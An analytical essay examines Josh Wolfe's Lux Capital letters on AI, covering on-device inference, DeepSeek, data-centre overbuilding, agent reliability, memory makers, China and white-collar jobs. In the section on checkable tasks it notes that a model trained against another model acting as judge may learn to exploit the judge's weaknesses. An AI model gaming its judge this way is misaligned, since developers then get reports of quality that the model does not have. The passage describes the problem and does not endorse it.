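The Apple researchers used the fact that some models leave most of their parameters idle at any moment. In the feed-forward layers of one model they tested, about 97% of the neurons output zero for a given token. They always kept the attention layers, about a third of the model, in DRAM. For the rest, they trained a small predictor to guess which neurons the next token would activate, and loaded only those. They also kept the neurons used for the last few tokens, since many would be needed again. They stored each neuron's two sets of parameters side by side because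 flash reads faster in large blocks.

On an Apple laptop chip, with room in DRAM for only half the model, each step reduced the time spent reading from flash:

| Method | Data read per token | Reading time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole model from flash | 13.4 GB | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half the model in DRAM | 6.7 GB | 1,090 ms |
| Add the predictor | 0.9 GB | 738 ms |
| Keep recently used neurons | 0.2 GB | 164 ms |
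| Store each neuron's parameters together | 0.2 GB | 87 ms |

Wolfe summarised this as cutting memory requirements by 50% "while maintaining performance". That is fair if performance means accuracy, which barely changed on three standard tests when Alizadeh and colleagues added the predictor. But they measured the speed gains against a crude method of reading from flash, not against a computer with enough memory to hold the model. They also ran their tests on two Macs and a PC with an Nvidia GPU, not on a phone. Their models were small, and several needed modifying before enough of their neurons went idle. Halving the memory such models need is useful on a laptop, but the largest models of 2024 were many times too big for any phone even at half size.

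On the podcast Wolfe suggested that 30% to 50% of inference might move onto devices, because people would trust Apple with their messages, photos and health data. In Lux Capital's Q4 2024 letter this became "up to 50%" over the next few years. "Up to" makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, and he didn't say whether he was counting requests or computation. Half of all requests could be short jobs, such as summarising a text message, that together use very little of the computing.

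Apple has not yet "reshaped" the industry as Wolfe hoped. In January 2026 it announced that its next generation of models, some of which run in data centres, would be based on Google's Gemini. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) extends the research on flash by doing some of the arithmetic inside the flash chips. This made inference about three to four times faster, but the paper still describes memory as a "critical bottleneck". The memory shortage that Wolfe had placed in 2023 has since returned.

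### Soldiers and breadlines

Part of the Q3 letter draws on Lux's AI summit in New York, attended by over 150 executives, founders, researchers and policymakers. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, argued there that national security now depends on technological competition as well as military equipment. Brigadier General Shane Reeves, the dean of West Point, said that "if our officers are not AI-enabled, we will lose". Wolfe took these remarks as support for investing in technology with both civilian and military uses, which Lux was already doing.

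He also reported that "fears of bread lines and mass unemployment" had given way to optimism about productivity. He offered no survey or employment figures, and many of the people in the room built or funded AI for a living. Three months earlier, he had counted fear of automation among the great anxieties of the age. In his next letter, for Q4, he wrote that AI's first disruption had largely affected lawyers, accountants, designers and marketers.

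He asked in that letter whether venture investors were immune. He imagined a firm that recorded every pitch and decision and used specialised models to advise on founders, markets and past mistakes. He concluded that AI could help investors disagree more usefully rather than replace them. He was more worried that AI that learns to imitate a person might lock people into their past tastes.

### DeepSeek and the Q4 letter

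The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 gave Wolfe much better evidence than Sakana had that AI could be developed efficiently. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek put the training cost of V3, the model from which it developed R1, at under $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments or the purchase of chips. Even so, DeepSeek had trained a large model from scratch for far less than investors thought necessary.

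Wolfe wrote that investors had poured tens of billions of dollars into models that others could copy, and that the pendulum had swung "decisively" towards open models, as Lux had anticipated. He named Hugging Face, Together and Sakana among the companies that stood to gain. But developers can combine efficiency with scale. The big companies kept building, and because DeepSeek had published its methods, a developer with 100,000 GPUs could apply them at that scale.

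His answer to China was "offensive openness", which meant welcoming foreign researchers, releasing software openly and spreading computing across many places. He noted that half the world's undergraduate AI researchers came from China. He also wrote that "democracies debug in daylight—dictatorships train in darkness". In the next paragraph, he credited R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with reviving interest in open-source AI. The leading American developers, by contrast, kept their models closed.

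Several of the letter's more specific predictions look weak. Wolfe expected Amazon eventually to absorb Anthropic, which has remained independent and has also bought computing power from Google. He said Microsoft's grip on OpenAI was tightening, although OpenAI had just announced Stargate with SoftBank and Oracle, and Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. He thought Meta would benefit from the data in WhatsApp, but WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so Meta cannot read them. He also predicted that AI agents would bring the "death of APIs" (the fixed interfaces through which programs exchange data), but developers have connected many of their agents through APIs.

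Wolfe also credited Lux's earlier letters with predicting that AI would shift towards on-device models, that memory makers would revive, and that gas and restarted nuclear plants would hold up better than small modular reactors. The Q3 letter contains the arguments for on-device models and gas, but nothing about modular reactors or restarts. He made the case for memory makers on the podcast about that letter, not in the letter.

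## The letters for 2025 and after: who profits from AI and what limits it

Wolfe's most recent public letter covers the first quarter of 2026 and was posted that May. Letters for the next two quarters do not appear to be public. Lux Capital's *Meet the people behind lux* page, which also lists the firm's posts, showed nothing newer at the end of August.

### Four builders and one market

In Lux Capital's Q2 2025 letter, Wolfe wrote that closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic earned gross margins of 50% to 70%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which here is mostly inference. It excludes training, which according to Wolfe used up both that margin and the developers' new capital. He wrote that open models such as Meta's Llama performed "nearly as well" and cost less to run, and suggested that investors might own some of each.

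How badly this squeezes a closed developer depends on how long its lead lasts. *Top Talent Flocks to AI Infrastructure* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese-language article published that August, quotes a partner at Andreessen Horowitz as saying that training a leading model costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At the margins Wolfe gives, a developer needs $7 billion to $10 billion of revenue to recover $5 billion, ideally before a cheaper open model catches up.

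Closed models now have only a short lead over open-weight ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. These figures may understate the lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

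"Nearly as well" was therefore a fair description, but Wolfe underestimated how much customers would pay for the remaining difference. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Yet according to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, these models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

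Developers also compete for researchers. Wolfe attacked deals in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the start-up, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The remaining staff and investors can be left with shares in a company that has lost its most valuable people. He called such deals a serious threat to American innovation and expected investors to write protections into their contracts.

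In the same letter, Wolfe praises Cognition, a Lux company, for its "masterful" recruitment of the team at Windsurf, a rival maker of coding tools. Google had just paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive. Cognition then bought the rest of the company in an ordinary acquisition and gave all the remaining employees a share of the proceeds. But Google's deal, which created the opportunity for Cognition, was the kind Wolfe was condemning.

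Wolfe extended the argument to the whole industry in Lux Capital's Q3 2025 letter. He wrote that the leading developers were "individually rational yet collectively irrational", because each was chasing 100% of the market while together they spent "400% or more in capex". Suppose four companies each expect to win a market that needs 100 data centres. Each builds 100, so the industry has 400, and 300 of them stand idle whoever wins. Yet a company that builds fewer risks losing the market to the others.

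The 400% is an illustration, and it assumes that the market stays the same size. If demand doubles every year, it fills all 400 data centres in two years. If demand grows by 20% a year, filling them takes more than seven and a half years, by which time many of the chips will be obsolete. Optical fibre, Wolfe's usual precedent, could go unused for much longer and still be usable when customers came. He also leaves out that a company with spare data centres can rent them to a rival. He expected most of the profit to go to Nvidia and the hyperscalers, although the hyperscalers are doing much of the spending that he considers excessive.

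So far demand has kept up. Dong reported that Andreessen Horowitz's partners told an audience that nearly every GPU is sold before it is made, and that GPU prices, which normally fall, had recovered. The partners were launching an AI infrastructure fund at the time. Advance orders also show only that buyers expect demand, and Wolfe argues that they expect too much.

If the partners are right, there is no glut yet. They had seen multi-day auctions of thousands of GPUs, with resellers charging four times the original price. But companies racing to overbuild would also bid up prices while the race lasted, so a shortage of chips today doesn't rule out idle data centres later.

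The partners expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to rise from about $700 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Dong. If demand grows more slowly than this spending, Wolfe's argument could still prove right, and the losses would fall on whoever had paid for the buildout. In Lux Capital's Q4 2025 letter, he had already noted that companies had started using debt, including borrowing they keep off their balance sheets.

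The stock market would be a poor test of that argument. In Lux Capital's Q1 2026 letter, Wolfe described a scenario in which the Nasdaq falls 10% to 15%, which he told Garfinkle was a "lower probability, high magnitude outcome". But the Nasdaq had fallen at least 10% from a peak in every year from 2022 to 2025. The unusual part of his scenario was a lasting return to value investing, and a few weeks of falling prices could not establish that or show that data centres were standing idle.

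### Five per cent of GDP, or two

Wolfe's figures for the size of the boom seem to contradict each other. In the Q2 2025 letter, he put AI capital spending at "roughly 5%" of American GDP, close to the 5.2% of the 2000 technology boom and the 6.7% of the 2005 housing boom. In the Q4 2025 letter, he wrote that the hyperscalers were about to spend over $600 billion in a year, or 2.1% of GDP.

Spending by the largest companies had risen from about 1.3% of GDP to 2.1%. American GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so Wolfe's figure of 5% would be $1.5 trillion, nearly four times the $400 billion he gave for those companies in the Q3 2025 letter. The 5% probably covers all business investment in computers, communications equipment and software, much of which has nothing to do with AI, so he was wrong to describe it as money "devoted to AI data infrastructure".

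He also wrote that only the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, at 3% of GDP, had been bigger. That can't be true of investment booms, since both booms in his earlier comparison were more than twice as large.

### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

Wolfe's best technical argument in these letters is about verification, which he called the "rate-limiting step for AI progress" in the Q2 2025 letter. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. For code, the checker can be a program that runs tests, so developers can score millions of attempts cheaply.

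Nobody can write such a program for the opening of a novel. Developers have to use either paid human judges, who are slow and disagree with each other, or another model. If the judge is a model, the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of writing better. Wolfe expected the winners to be companies that could turn matters of taste into something a computer can score. Coding is one of the easiest kinds of work to check, which helps Cognition.

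He added that AI agents still couldn't book a flight from New York to San Francisco properly, and offered a sum to explain why. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 50 steps in a row right is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

The calculation is correct, but it explains only part of the flight problem. Wolfe's examples are mostly about preferences, such as whether a traveller would accept a later flight to get an aisle seat. Even an agent that never made a mistake would still have to learn those preferences.

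The sum also assumes that a single error ruins the task and that the agent never notices and repairs one. Repairs make a large difference:

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 60.5% |
| Half | 77.8% |
| Nine in ten | 95.1% |

It also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. In practice, an agent may misunderstand one task completely and do the next perfectly. If its errors cluster in a few tasks, it completes more of the others than the calculation implies.

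METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how these errors add up on real tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, a one-hour horizon implies 98.9% reliability per minute, almost exactly Wolfe's figure.

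Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On the same assumption, that implies about 99.96% reliability per minute, so a model would complete 50 one-minute steps 98% of the time. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to harder tasks. Still, Wolfe's "brutal" arithmetic described the agents of early 2025, and agents became much more reliable within two years.

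His point about taste has held up better. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this difficulty has slowed progress but not stopped it.

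### Memory makers, and AI outside the data centre

Ten years before Wolfe's Q3 2025 letter, Nvidia was worth $15 billion and Intel $150 billion. When he wrote it, Nvidia was worth $4.5 trillion. He expected "the same inversion" to favour SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all high-bandwidth memory and also make flash.

Wolfe wrote that two conditions together might upset the assumption of endless demand for data centres. Half of inference would move onto people's devices, which would use flash memory, and demand for the high-bandwidth memory attached to GPUs would stay high. The first condition makes the second less likely, because work that moves to a phone no longer needs a GPU in a data centre. Both can hold only if total use of AI grows fast enough to make up for the work that leaves, and in that case data centres would stay busy.

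Wolfe said this future would be good for Lux's investments in "edge inference" chips, "from Mythic to Majestic". Edge inference means running models on or near the device that uses them. Mythic designs chips that do arithmetic inside flash memory, so it fits the forecast well. Majestic is probably Majestic Labs, which is designing servers with very large memories that would go into data centres.

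Wolfe was right about the memory makers. SK Hynix's shares had already more than tripled in 2025 when Lux posted the letter, but he had made the case on Lux's podcast a year earlier, before most of that rise. Dong reported that in August 2026 Andreessen Horowitz's partners said memory makers needed three years of production to fill existing orders.

Data centres caused the shortage, however, which was not the reason he had given. High-bandwidth memory takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and laptops. That makes it more expensive to run AI on a device, which works against the other half of his forecast. In June 2026 Apple blamed AI when it raised its prices, saying it had "never seen a component price increase this much", according to a headline in Fortune. In the Q1 2026 letter, Wolfe said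 Lux had been right about both edge inference and high-bandwidth memory, but only the memory forecast had clearly come true.

In the same letter, Wolfe makes a larger bet against data centres. Lux incubated Flourish, which is trying to build AI that works more like a brain. Flourish's co-founder Thomas Reardon is also a venture partner at Lux. The company raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion from investors including Lux and Jeff Bezos, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). Wolfe wrote that the growth in capital spending on data centres was "unsustainable" and that AI at the edge would "dwarf" AI in data centres.

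His main evidence is that a human brain runs on 20 watts, while training a leading model takes 600 megawatts, 30 million times as much power. But he also says that training takes 16 weeks, while a human takes 16 years to grow up. Training therefore uses about as much energy as 570,000 brains do in their first 16 years. Many millions of people can share a trained model, so the training energy per user is less than one brain uses in that time, though running the model takes more energy.

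Wolfe also contrasts people, who keep learning, with models, which stop when their training ends. This is a real weakness, but he overstates it when he writes that updating a model with last night's scores means retraining it from scratch, since models can look the scores up.

### Bits, atoms and germs

Wolfe wrote in the Q3 2025 letter that America ruled "the realm of bits", meaning software, while China was consolidating "the dominion of atoms", meaning manufacturing and materials. He counted nearly 7,000 new American AI companies since 2013. China installs about 300,000 industrial robots a year and refines nearly all the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and weapons.

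China had shown the strength of this position a few weeks earlier. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earth exports, then suspended them for a year after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. In the Q4 2025 letter Wolfe applied the same reasoning to drones. Both sides in some wars use drones with Chinese parts, so China could weaken one side by refusing to sell it motors.

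The other half of the contrast is weaker. In Raschka's comparison, the open-weight model closest to the frontier is Chinese, and the best American one is almost twice as far behind the frontier. China is therefore strong in the kind of software that Wolfe has championed since 2023. America's lead in AI also depends on manufacturing, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan.

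His answer to unreliable partners was the "Diode Doctrine", from Lux Capital's Q1 2025 letter. A diode lets electric current through in only one direction. Lux and its companies would share money and information freely with partners, and cut off any partner that betrayed them. To be able to do that, they would keep spare suppliers, such as several rocket companies and more than one chip factory. Game theorists have long known that such a strategy encourages cooperation between parties that deal with each other repeatedly. It depends on being able to leave a partner, though, and a buyer of rare earths can't easily stop buying from China.

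Wolfe was more accurate about tariffs. He suggested in the same letter that countries such as Japan and South Korea might pay a premium for certainty about American trade policy. Within months Japan had pledged to invest $550 billion in America in return for lower tariffs, and South Korea later pledged $350 billion.

His view of biological weapons changed more than his view of China. In 2023 he had called an attack with a downloaded virus very unlikely. In the Q3 2025 letter he wrote that AI, open-source genetic design and cheaper biological manufacturing were making biological attacks easier to carry out. An attack that once required hundreds of specialists might soon need only a few people with "modest skills", equipment and malice. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards to some new models because they could not rule out that the models would help such people.

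By then Lux also had a commercial interest in defending against the threat. It had co-founded Valthos with Kathleen McMahon, who had run the life-sciences business at Palantir, a data-analysis company. Valthos works on detecting engineered germs and responding to them, and OpenAI has also invested in it. Wolfe still wanted defenders to move fast and use the same algorithms as attackers, but he now argued that defence was too slow and that companies would have to work closely with government to speed it up. He did not say whether the danger had changed his mind about releasing the weights of biological models.

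### White-collar work and superhuman intelligence

In May 2025 Wolfe was still describing AI as a partner, writing in the Q1 2025 letter that the history of machines was one of "partnership—not replacement". Not all of his examples support this. He cites the women who once worked as "computers", doing calculations by hand, but electronic computers eliminated that job.

By August he had become much gloomier. In the Q2 2025 letter he wrote that nurses and manual workers were fairly safe, but white-collar workers were vulnerable, and "doubly vulnerable if they're not sweating". Three months later he wrote that AI might be "a deflationary scythe through white-collar work". In the Q4 2025 letter he wrote that AI and other new technologies "will displace jobs" while creating abilities that had never existed. He is more hopeful in the Q1 2026 letter, where he predicts that live human presence and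 judgement will become more valuable as AI spreads.

His evidence for the scythe was that shares in the advisory companies Accenture, Capgemini and Gartner had fallen by more than 30%. Share prices reflect what investors expect and are weak evidence of how many people have lost their jobs. Accenture and Gartner had also lost business that year because the American government was cutting its spending on consultants.

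Lux profits if Wolfe is right. He praised Cognition, the legal company Crosby and the customer-service company Maven AGI for each "automating a specialized labor market". His reassurance to manual workers is also hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for Physical Intelligence's work on robots.

In the Q2 2025 letter, Wolfe described superhuman intelligence as "imminent," though he also wrote that agents could not book a flight. He gave no date or definition, and he did not discuss whether people could control such a system. In the Q1 2026 letter, he instead stressed how far AI still had to go and wrote that nobody could yet build a fly.

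Evidence from later in 2026 makes "imminent" easier to defend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read this as a sign that AI might be improving itself with little human help within a year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Faster progress also doesn't show how far AI will advance.

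Wolfe was more relaxed about his own profession, venture investing. In the Q4 2025 letter, he wrote that AI would wipe out much of the advantage of investors who analyse public companies, because models can read accounts faster and better than people. He argued that venture investors would keep their advantage because no database covers companies that don't exist yet. That lack of data protects Lux's access to founders, but not its work of judging them. A year earlier, Wolfe had imagined handing part of that work to AI.
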